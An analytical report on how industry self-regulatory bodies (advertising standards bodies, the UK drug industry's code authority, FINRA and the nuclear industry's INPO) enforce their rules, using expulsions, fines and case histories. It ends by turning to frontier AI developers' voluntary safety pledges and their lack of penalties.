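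About two-thirds of the advertisers that NAD referred in 2017 and 2018 had never taken part in one of its cases before. Companies that regularly use NAD have another reason to obey it. Procter & Gamble, for instance, filed complaints against several rivals in 2025 and answered complaints about its own toothpaste and whitening strips. It could hardly expect its rivals to follow decisions in its favor if it ignored the decisions against it. Newcomers don't have this reason to comply, so the threat of the FTC matters more for them.

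### The ASA's list of offenders and other penalties

The ASA has more ways to penalise an advertiser than NAD does. If a company keeps a misleading claim on its own website, the ASA can publish the company's name and details of the problem until it complies. The ASA designs these entries to appear when customers search for the company. It can also ask search engines to remove the company's paid advertisements, and buy its own search advertisements to publicise the breach. For influencers who repeatedly hide that they are advertising, it can list their names for up to three months and warn users about them on the platform.

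CAP can also advise media owners to refuse an advertiser's business and ask its member associations to withdraw trading privileges. Royal Mail, for example, can take away its bulk mail discount, which can make a direct-mail campaign prohibitively expensive. An advertiser that seriously or persistently breaks the rules on taste or social responsibility may have to get its posters approved in advance for two years.

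Losing the postal discount resembles the threat that a chemical distributor faces when its suppliers insist on an audit. In both cases, a company outside the self-regulatory body takes away something the firm needs for its business. However, the penalty does not affect an advertiser that sells only through social media, because it has no use for bulk mail. Media owners also lose income when they refuse an advertisement.

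If these sanctions fail, the ASA can refer the advertiser to Trading Standards, the local authority service that enforces consumer law. The ASA names these advertisers on its website. Trading Standards then decides whether to investigate. The service that handled the ASA's referrals could obtain formal undertakings from traders or prosecute them, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The ASA calls this legal backing a "vital weapon" that it does not need to use often.

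ASA rulings have much stronger backing in television. British broadcasters must follow them as a condition of their licences. If a broadcaster persistently breaks the advertising code, the ASA can refer it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its licence. The broadcaster therefore has much more to lose than the advertiser, and it controls whether the advertisement runs.

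The ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements in 2025, and its work led advertisers to change or remove 22,383 advertisements, according to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. The second figure includes advertisements that the ASA found through its own monitoring, so dividing it by the number that drew complaints does not give a success rate. The number changed or removed was 34 percent lower than in 2024, which could mean that advertisers behaved better or that the ASA caught fewer of those breaking the rules. The total does not show which.

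Few of these cases reach a formal ruling. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the ASA published 280 rulings after formal investigation in 2024 and 112 in the first half of 2025. It secured compliance in 96 percent of formal investigations in 2025, against a target of 97 percent.

### What high compliance rates leave out

The 96 percent figure measures what advertisers do after the ASA has caught them, so it is little guide to how many break the rules. The ASA's own surveys of online advertising are better evidence of that, and their results vary greatly by sector.

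In early 2025 the ASA collected nearly 6,000 online advertisements for alcohol and related products, and 96 percent appeared to comply with the alcohol rules. But when it checked influencers on Instagram and TikTok, only about 57 percent of their advertisements were properly labelled as advertising, while 9 percent had unclear labels and 34 percent had none. The properly labelled share was still clearly higher than the 35 percent the ASA found in 2021, although that survey covered only Instagram.

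A body that waits for complaints learns mostly about breaches that somebody has a reason to report. This is a bigger problem for NAD, because competitors bring about three-quarters of its cases. Verizon will notice when T-Mobile exaggerates how much its customers save, because Verizon may lose customers. If every company in an industry exaggerates in the same way, none has much reason to complain.

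NAD replies that it looks for such gaps itself. Its monitoring programme gives priority to advertisements that target vulnerable people, exploit consumers' fears or make claims that consumers can't check. The ASA has gone further, raising the share of its regulatory resources spent on proactive work from 5 percent in 2012 to 45 percent by the end of 2025. Its software scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements in 2025. This proactive work is a good answer to the complaint about selection, at least for advertising that the software can capture.

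The delay in rulings is harder to fix. In May, NAD ruled on T-Mobile commercials that Verizon had challenged, including one called "Holidays Are Coming in Hot". By the time a body rules on a seasonal campaign, the advertiser may no longer need the ads and can comply without losing anything. NAD has a fast track for simpler disputes, which handled 26 cases in 2025. The ASA and CAP try to prevent breaches instead, and their advice team answered 4,343 individual queries from businesses that year.

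Neither NAD nor the ASA normally fines an advertiser. If a misleading claim earns a company $100,000 a month in extra profit and a ruling takes six months, a company that stops as soon as it loses keeps $600,000 and counts as compliant. It then has a financial reason to do the same again, unless publicity or a regulator costs it at least that much. A high compliance rate may therefore show only that companies lose little by complying.

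The ASA argues that the damage to an advertiser's reputation can be significant. That is probably true of a bank or a supermarket, but less so of an online seller that can change its name. When the ASA acted against online pharmacies advertising weight-loss injections, some did not respond at all, according to *ASA bans online pharmacy adverts for weight loss injections*. Piotr Ozieranski, of the University of Bath, called for penalties linked to a company's turnover and the risk to patients. The ASA can refer such pharmacies to regulators that can fine them or act against their licences, but any fine comes only after the ASA's own penalties have failed.

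### Why the drug industry suspended Novo Nordisk

Medicines promotion is an exception to the rule that advertising bodies don't remove members. Every member of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) must follow its code on promoting prescription medicines. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) hears complaints and runs the code independently of the association, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) explains.

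In March 2023 the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk from membership for two years. Novo Nordisk had sponsored a course, offered on LinkedIn, that trained health professionals to set up weight-loss services. The PMCPA investigated from June 2021 to November 2022 and found the course "clearly linked" to the promotion of Saxenda, the company's weight-loss drug, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. The PMCPA found at least seven breaches, including conduct likely to discredit the industry.

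The PMCPA had already ruled that Novo Nordisk had broken the code. The ABPI's board asked for a further audit of the company's compliance procedures and then chose the penalty. Not having to rule on the breach itself probably made the board's decision easier. When legislators asked the American Chemistry Council to expel three makers of flame retardants, no independent body had ruled on the accusations, and the council defended its members.

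Under the suspension, Novo Nordisk lost its places on all ABPI groups, including the board, and its access to the association's information and briefings, according to Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years*. It could still sell its medicines. One of its senior managers was a former president of the ABPI, so the board was at least willing to punish a well-connected company.

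Novo Nordisk remained subject to the code and to the PMCPA throughout its suspension, according to Aesthetics Journal's *ABPI suspends Novo Nordisk membership*. Expulsion would have ended their authority over the company. Novo Nordisk accepted the decision and said it would keep following the code.

Novo Nordisk had to show improvement before its membership was restored. *Novo Nordisk ABPI membership restored* (2025) reports that the PMCPA audited the company's procedures and management, and that in March 2025 the ABPI's board accepted that it had made "clear, significant, and sustained improvements". The audits are better evidence of change than the company's own assurances, but they examined procedures, and good procedures do not guarantee good conduct. The PMCPA also found Novo Nordisk in breach again over its work with pharmacists, but did not impose the heaviest censure, according to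 Pink Sheet's *UK ABPI Suspends Novo Nordisk Over Code Breach*. This does not prove that the suspension failed, because a later ruling can concern earlier conduct.

In 2016, the ABPI had suspended another large company, the British arm of the Japanese drug maker Astellas. Astellas had presented a promotional meeting in Milan as an advisory board and given the PMCPA false information during the investigation. The ABPI initially suspended it for one year, then added a second.

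Such penalties are still rare. Novo Nordisk's was the eighth suspension for breaking the code in 40 years, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI after code breach*. But the ABPI has suspended multinational companies, whereas the seven signatories that PRI removed managed only a tiny share of its members' assets. Suspending a member is easier for an association than expelling one because it expects the member, and the member's fees, to come back.

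## Securities brokers: expulsion backed by law

A broker that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) expels has to stop selling securities to the public, because American law requires most firms in that business to join a self-regulatory body and FINRA is the only one open to them. Novo Nordisk, by contrast, could keep selling medicines while suspended from its trade association.

FINRA is nevertheless a private organisation, funded mainly by its members' fees. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began in 1939. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews FINRA's penalties, also approves its rules and can add to them or delete them. In June 2026 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, said that FINRA may take the first step in disciplining a firm but the SEC holds the power to shut the firm out of the market, according to Financial Planning's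 *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

A firm's owner cannot avoid FINRA's authority by not registering. Eric Smith, the founder and majority owner of Consulting Services Support Corporation, argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered. A federal appeals court rejected his argument that same month, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

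### Expelling a firm that had already quit

Leaving FINRA doesn't prevent an expulsion either. Reid & Rudiger, a New York broker with nine salespeople, asked to withdraw from the industry at the end of April 2026. At the start of June FINRA cancelled the firm's registration for unpaid fees. On 17 June FINRA expelled the firm anyway and barred its two founders from working for any other broker, according to Kelly (2026) in *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*.

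FINRA found that the firm and its founders had traded excessively in 20 customers' accounts, which earned them commissions but made it almost impossible for the customers to profit. The customers paid about $2 million in commissions and trading costs and lost about $2.7 million. In several accounts the trading amounted to churning, which is excessive trading with intent to defraud or reckless disregard for the customer. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

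PRI would have recorded Reid & Rudiger as a voluntary departure. FINRA could still expel the firm because its by-laws let it discipline former members for two years after they leave. The expulsion came too late to protect any customers, since the firm was already closing. The bars on the two founders probably mattered more, because without them the founders could have opened or joined another firm.

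### Eight years of proceedings against Alpine Securities

A firm that fights its expulsion can delay it for years. FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and a hearing panel decides it. The panel's decision becomes final after 45 days, according to FINRA, unless the firm appeals to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council or the council takes up the case itself. The firm can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal appeals court.

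Alpine Securities, a small broker in Salt Lake City, has used nearly all of these steps. FINRA's appeal panel found that Alpine introduced a fee of $5,000 a month per account, unrelated to any service, to make customers close their accounts. To pay the fee, it then took cash and securities from customers who stayed, without their permission. The panel also found that over three days Alpine declared every holding worth $1,500 or less "worthless" and bought each one for a penny, acquiring 2,235 holdings worth $349,340 from more than 1,400 accounts (FINRA, 2025).

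The case began with a 2018 examination, according to AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality*. Most of the later dates below come from AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FINRA examines Alpine | Leads to a complaint in 2019 |
| March 2022 | Hearing panel rules | Expulsion, more than $2.3 million in restitution, and an order to stop the misconduct |
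| April 2023 | FINRA starts an expedited case | FINRA tries to expel Alpine for breaking the order |
| November 2024 | Federal appeals court rules | No expedited expulsion until the SEC has reviewed it |
| March 2025 | FINRA's appeal panel rules | Expulsion upheld, restitution cut to about $803,000 |
| April 2025 | Alpine applies to the SEC | Expulsion on hold during the review |
| June 2026 | District court rules | Alpine's constitutional lawsuit dismissed |

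Alpine had kept its membership while it appealed, so FINRA started the expedited case to expel it without waiting for the ordinary appeal to finish. By FINRA's count, Alpine had broken the panel's order more than 35,000 times and charged more than $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

In November 2024 the appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine immediately, which could have put the firm out of business before any government official had looked at the case. The Constitution limits how far a private body can exercise government power without official supervision. The ruling was preliminary and applied to expedited expulsions, and FINRA changed its rules to comply. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's argument that the ruling should have gone further.

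The ruling weakens the threat of expulsion against a firm willing to litigate. The $4 million Alpine allegedly overcharged during its appeal is about five times the restitution it now has to pay. But the appeal also corrected mistakes. FINRA's appeal panel found that enforcement staff had not proved some of Alpine's other fees unreasonable, and reduced the restitution by about two-thirds.

The SEC's review has also been slow. Alpine asked for extra time, and a 43-day government shutdown caused further delay, so the last brief was not due until 13 January 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025). In early June the SEC's docket, *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471*, listed six scheduling orders and no decision, more than four years after the hearing panel first ordered the expulsion.

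Meanwhile the SEC had itself sued Alpine. In September 2025 a federal court in Nevada found Alpine and two executives liable for selling customers' "worthless" securities and transferring others that the firm considered abandoned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alpine, Executives Liable to SEC for Client Account Handling* (2025). The SEC had therefore persuaded a judge of much of the misconduct before it decided whether FINRA could expel Alpine for it.

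Judge Howell dismissed Alpine's constitutional challenge largely because the SEC can review FINRA's decisions. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar challenges, told Financial Planning that this review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on the evidence FINRA gathered. But the SEC sometimes disagrees with FINRA. In a 2023 case against Southeast Investments, it upheld findings that the firm had failed to keep 16 emails and lacked a proper system for retaining them, but set aside FINRA's other findings (SEC, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Reissuing Previous Opinion and Order*, 2026).

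Alpine said it would appeal again. The judges who ruled against Smith also raised doubts about whether FINRA and the SEC can decide such cases without a jury. If courts required jury trials, expulsions would probably take even longer.

### How many firms FINRA expels

The table's yearly disciplinary figures come from FINRA and can be compared with its membership, which fell from 3,394 firms in 2021 to 3,249 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. The last column includes surrendered profits as well as fines.

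| Year | Firms expelled | Expelled per 1,000 members | Firms suspended | Individuals barred | Fines ordered ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 246 | 60.7 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 269 | 97.9 |
| 2022 | 7 | 2.1 | 3 | 227 | 64.4 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 178 | 103.2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 182 | 75.6 |

FINRA expelled an average of about 1.1 firms per 1,000 members a year. That is at least three times the rate at which PRI removed investors for weak practice, but still low for a body that can compel firms to answer its questions. The yearly counts are too low to show a trend, since one more expulsion in 2021 would have doubled that year's rate.

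FINRA barred 1,102 individuals over the five years and expelled 19 firms, or 58 people barred for every firm expelled. A bar lets FINRA remove the person responsible without closing a business that employs many others. The voluntary bodies in the earlier sections have no comparable penalty, since they can discipline a company but cannot stop its managers from working elsewhere in the industry.

Expulsions also account for few of the firms that leave FINRA. In 2025, 163 firms left and 98 joined. Firms merge or close for many reasons, and some probably leave because they expect a penalty. Their owners and brokers, however, remain under FINRA's jurisdiction for a time.

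FINRA's series ends in 2024. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts fines for 2025 at $74.2 million, a figure not directly comparable with the totals above because those include surrendered profits. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reported that total fines rose in 2025 but that fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to ten. The compensation FINRA ordered for customers fell by 35 percent, to about $15 million.

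### Whether FINRA expels small firms and fines large ones

Executives of small brokers have complained for years that FINRA singles them out because they lack the money and influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Both Alpine and Reid & Rudiger were small. But about nine in ten FINRA members are small firms, with no more than 150 salespeople, so an impartial body would also expel mostly small firms. Without any bias, the chance that all 19 firms expelled from 2020 to 2024 would be small is about 14 percent (0.9 to the power of 19).

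FINRA's annual figures don't classify expulsions by size of firm, so the next best way to check whether it favours large firms is to compare penalties for similar offences. The June 2025 list includes both Alpine's expulsion and a $650,000 fine for J.P. Morgan Securities, whose parent earns that much in about six minutes. The offences were too different for the difference in penalties to show favouritism. J.P. Morgan had filed late and inaccurate notices about share offerings, whereas Alpine had taken its customers' property.

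Robinhood, a trading app with millions of customers, is a more troubling example. In June 2021 FINRA fined it $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution for failures that included giving customers false information. The fine was more than half of all the fines FINRA imposed that year, but Robinhood remained a member. FINRA could reasonably argue that Robinhood had not set out to steal from anyone. Expelling it would also have forced millions of people to move their accounts. Expelling any very large broker would cause similar disruption, however serious its offence, so expulsion is probably not a realistic threat to the largest firms.

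Even without bias, small firms would be more likely to face expulsion, because they often cannot pay a fine large enough to match the harm they caused. FINRA considers a firm's ability to pay, and it reduced a fine for American Trust Investment Services partly because of the firm's limited revenue. If a firm with little money commits serious fraud, expulsion may be the only heavy penalty left.

But fraud charges do not always lead to expulsion. In November 2026 FINRA penalised Spartan Capital $3.18 million over charges that included fraud in selling shares of companies that had not yet gone public. It also suspended Spartan's owner and former chief executive, John Lowry, from the industry for two years (Kelly, 2026, *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million...*).

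FINRA expelled Alpine and Reid & Rudiger for harming customers, but it can suspend firms for much less. It once suspended Alpine for not filing an accurate audit report and withdrew the suspension when Alpine filed one (SEC, 2023). The UN Global Compact, by contrast, removes companies for not submitting reports and hardly ever for their conduct.

A suspension works only if the firm stops trading. FINRA suspended Percival Financial Partners, a Maryland broker, in April 2023 because it had not filed an accurate audit report. FINRA reminded the firm at least six times that it was still suspended, but the chief executive let the firm keep doing business. Two years later FINRA fined the firm and the chief executive $150,000 jointly. It also fined him another $15,000 and suspended him from management roles for two years, but it did not expel the firm. If a body tolerates this, other suspended firms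 have little reason to stop trading, even if the law lets the body close them.

### Where the brokers go and who pays the fines

When FINRA expels a firm, the firm's brokers can look for work elsewhere unless FINRA has barred them too. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the 2005 to 2015 records of about 1.2 million American financial advisers in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, which included customer settlements and regulatory penalties. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

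Employers did punish misconduct, and about half of the advisers lost their jobs after it. But 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders than usual. A customer settlement doesn't prove guilt, because a firm may pay to end a weak complaint, but the high rate of repeat misconduct suggests that these records help identify brokers who will harm customers.

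Offenders may also influence the people they join. Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham studied mergers between advisory firms in *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), because a merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose. An adviser was 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct after gaining a colleague with a record of it. Dispersing an expelled firm's staff breaks up the group, but it could therefore also spread misconduct to the firms that hire them.

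FINRA addresses this problem by requiring a firm that hires too many brokers from expelled firms to record their calls with customers. Joseph Stone Capital, in Garden City, New York, was subject to the rule but let its brokers do business on their mobile phones without a reliable way to record every call. FINRA fined it $35,000 in April 2025.

Fines are harder to enforce once a firm or broker has left the industry. A federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. FINRA can expel a firm or suspend a broker for not paying, which is a strong threat to anyone who wants to stay in business but has little effect on those it has already removed. The table shows fines ordered, so FINRA will have collected less.

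### Whether industry funding makes FINRA slow

Brokers fund FINRA, so critics suspect that it goes easy on them. But unlike PRI's signatories, brokers who resent a penalty cannot stop paying their fees and stay in business. FINRA also loses very little by expelling one of its more than 3,000 firms.

The fines create the opposite suspicion, that FINRA punishes firms to raise money. FINRA limits how it spends them to uses that include investor education, help with compliance, and rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low, according to its report on fine money. These limits reduce the incentive but do not remove it, because FINRA would otherwise have to find money for reserves or training elsewhere.

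Members cannot leave FINRA, but they can still press it to be more lenient. InvestmentNews reported that lawyers who analysed FINRA's 2025 statistics described "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. In June 2026 an outside review recommended changes to make enforcement more transparent, consistent and efficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026). More consistency would help small firms that feel unfairly treated, but it would also help customers of any large firm that is now punished too lightly.

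The evidence that FINRA is slow is stronger than the evidence that it is lenient. In 2017 FINRA warned Sonenshine & Company, a New York firm, that it was not following rules against money laundering. FINRA discovered in 2021 that the firm was still breaking them, and fined it $20,000 in April 2025. In the Alpine case, FINRA's own examination, hearing and appeal took about seven years, so the courts and the SEC account for only part of the delay.

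The best-known failure is Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Madoff had held senior posts at NASD, and his brokerage was a member. In the same company he ran an investment advisory business that sent customers statements for trades he had never made. By the end, those statements showed about $65 billion. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that examiners had found facts that deserved further inquiry. FINRA argued in its defence, correctly, that it had no legal authority over investment advisers, but its examiners regularly inspected the company where the fraud took place.

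Industry funding cannot be the whole explanation for the industry body's failure to catch Madoff, because the SEC, a government agency with authority over advisers, did no better. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and had never investigated them competently.

Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars, followed a similar pattern. The same FINRA committee found that between 2003 and 2005 NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates of deposit his firm sold might be fraudulent. NASD's staff doubted that the certificates were legally securities and did not pursue the matter far enough. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected a fraud since 1997, but the SEC did not stop Stanford until 2009.

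Both men were eventually sentenced to more than 100 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than any industry body could impose. The threat of such penalties had not deterred them, because for years neither FINRA nor the SEC followed up the evidence it had.

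## Nuclear power: a small group, shared insurance and a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the nuclear industry lost much of the public's trust. Nuclear companies had reason to fear that another serious accident at any plant would put them all out of business, whereas honest brokers stayed in business after Bernard Madoff's arrest. The industry had many other troubles too. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) reports that utilities ordered 237 plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97.

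The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since, according to INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. In January 2025, INPO had 22 members and a budget of about $110 million (roughly $5 million per member), most of it from dues.

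### Inspectors, rankings and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. In 2007 a typical team had 15 to 20 people, some of them from other companies' plants. Inspectors who run similar equipment at their own plants are hard to fool. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and checks whether the plant has fixed the faults found in the last inspection. The early Responsible Care reviews, by contrast, did not test emergency plans.

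The team rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). INPO tells the company's chief executive the rating in private. At a yearly conference, though, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, put attendance at 100 percent. Canadian chemical executives also met to compare progress, but INPO's members have to explain a rating that somebody else gave them.

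A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides it. NEIL reads INPO's inspection reports, and the results affect what members pay, although INPO does not say by how much.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so its customers share its losses. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) charged one Texas plant $4.785 million for a year and allowed NEIL to demand a further ten times that amount. The owner of a well-run plant could therefore receive a large bill for an accident elsewhere, which gives it a good reason to care how other companies run their reactors.

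The NRC enforces the law and can fine a company or close its plant. INPO sets stricter standards than the law but has no such powers. If INPO's inspectors find a violation that a company should have reported to the NRC but didn't, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it.

### The warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's decline in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given ample warning, but the company did not deny the warnings and accepted "full responsibility" for its inadequate response.

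INPO gave the first of these warnings after an inspection in December 1984. Its inspectors told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected head office to overrule them if they tried. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave Peach Bottom a rating of 5. The executives were so defensive at the meeting that followed that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 Pate met both men privately, after operators mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor.

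In June 1986 the NRC also criticised the operators' "generally complacent attitude" and fined the company $200,000 for their errors. INPO inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement, and raised the rating to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive.

Neither INPO nor the NRC seems to have known how bad things were in the control room. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, and when that changed nothing, they went to the NRC. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), operators had been sleeping on duty and had sometimes left the control room unattended. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down.

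INPO then spent nine months trying to persuade the company that its leadership was at fault. In September the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consulting firm had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems began at head office, and that the company had known his view for weeks. INPO inspected again that month and rated the plant 5 again. At a meeting in October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

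In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation of the sleeping operators and agreed only after Pate insisted. The files included a report that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate told the board committee that the company had disciplined operators and plant managers, but "no one in the corporate organization appears to have been held accountable". He asked for copies to go to every director, to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the heads of the NRC, all of whom had some power over Philadelphia Electric that INPO lacked.

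Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues" and that Philadelphia Electric Company had already hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear operations. J. Lee Everett was still chief executive when he introduced the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, but Joseph Paquette had replaced him by September 1988. The NRC also fined some of the employees, and its fine on the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

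Pate's letter may have hastened the change in the company's leadership. But the plant had been closed for nine months when he wrote it, and the NRC had already rejected the company's attempt to blame the operators alone. Neither INPO's private warnings in the two years before the shutdown nor the NRC's $200,000 fine had achieved much.

### Why INPO has never expelled a member

INPO did not suspend Philadelphia Electric, even after twice rating its plant 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that suspension "has never been needed". INPO's 2025 chapter still describes suspension as a last resort and lists how INPO has dealt with defiant members: its chief executive spoke to theirs, it went to their boards, or they appeared before its own board. The list does not include suspension, so INPO has probably never used it. Every licence holder's membership has been continuous,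 so INPO has not expelled anyone either.

The American chemical association's record of no expulsions coincided with weak enforcement, but weak enforcement does not explain INPO's identical record well. INPO gives plants bad ratings, revisits those plants early, and takes its complaints to directors. Offenders have not avoided punishment by resigning, either.

A likelier reason is that suspension would do too much damage. According to INPO, it would limit a company's ability to get insurance, and the NRC does not allow a plant to operate without insurance. Suspending a member could therefore close its reactors, which the NRC can do directly. INPO could also lose access to the plant that most needed inspecting.

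### Whether the plants became safer

INPO's figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of what they were. Performance was still close to its best at the end of 2024, although emergency shutdowns had become more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024.

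It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear company joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. Government also became stricter after Three Mile Island, before Congress pushed back in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Equipment improved too, and INPO itself credits new steam generators with some of the progress. Owners also had a financial reason to keep reactors running, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

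One of INPO's narrower campaigns is somewhat better evidence. In 2016 INPO noticed that operators were making more basic errors. It made more than 20 visits to the plants responsible over the next two years, and reports a lasting improvement. The visits may not have caused it, since a bad year is often followed by a better one anyway.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the industry's transformation, Joseph Rees considers its self-regulation a surprising success. His interviews, well over a hundred of them, are good evidence of how the industry came to take INPO seriously, but they cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also treats INPO as a success, and as an exception to what people normally expect of a regulator that an industry sets up and pays for.

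High output also does not guarantee safety. In 2002, well into the period of improvement, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have serious corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO partly blamed a weak safety culture and told every other plant to study the event.

### The dispute over confidential ratings

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out how INPO rates it. Peach Bottom got its first rating of 5 more than a year before the shutdown, and its neighbours had no way of knowing. Critics can fairly say that this secrecy protects the company at the expense of the people an accident would harm.

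INPO replies that its inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who will speak openly only if they trust INPO to use what they say privately and constructively. This is a strong argument for keeping the interviews secret, because an operator who expects a lawyer to read an admission will probably not make it. It is a weaker argument for hiding the rating, which INPO could publish without repeating what anyone said. However, inspectors might hesitate to give a plant a 5, the worst rating, if it would be made public.

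Secrecy did not make Philadelphia Electric's executives candid. In November 1987, weeks after INPO had again found serious problems, they were telling outside groups that Peach Bottom was doing well.

INPO does not publish its ratings, but some of those who can act on them have access. The insurer reads the reports, rival chief executives see the ranking, and INPO encourages plants to let the NRC look at their results. PRI also keeps its list of failing investors confidential, but it has no insurer or regulator behind it. In nuclear power, the public has to trust the NRC to notice what INPO does not publish. POGO, a watchdog group, once counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified.

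### What the arrangement depended on

Other industries have envied INPO. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission asked whether oil companies could create a similar body to supplement government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Ellis, a former head of INPO, was more doubtful, and subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Four conditions seem to have mattered most to INPO's success.

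American nuclear plants have used two main types of reactor, so an engineer from one plant can judge another, and a lesson about steam generators applies to dozens of sites. The technology is now becoming more varied. Reactors of five designs started their first chain reactions between June and early November 2026, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). INPO has begun to recruit advanced reactor companies, starting with TerraPower, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

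When INPO began, most utilities had their own territories, so a company lost no sales by showing another its mistakes. The arrangement can evidently survive some competition, since utilities that now compete still share reports of accidents and broken equipment, though not data about power markets.

Plant owners have to buy insurance, and they have to buy it from an insurer that reads INPO's reports. If they could switch to one that didn't, a bad rating would cost them less.

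A company that defied INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC, which licenses nuclear plants. At Peach Bottom, the NRC's authority mattered more than the insurance. Philadelphia Electric had agreed in November 1984 to let its insurer, NEIL, see INPO's reports, but its operators were still sleeping on duty until the NRC closed the plant.

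## AI safety pledges: what was promised and what followed breaches

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have signed several joint safety pledges since 2023. None of the main pledges includes a penalty for breaking it. Unlike nuclear companies, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether they have kept their pledges, and outsiders have to judge from what the developers publish.

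| Pledge | Companies | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Nobody in particular | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | The company, with outside help if it chooses | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | 6 | The members themselves | None announced |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | None |

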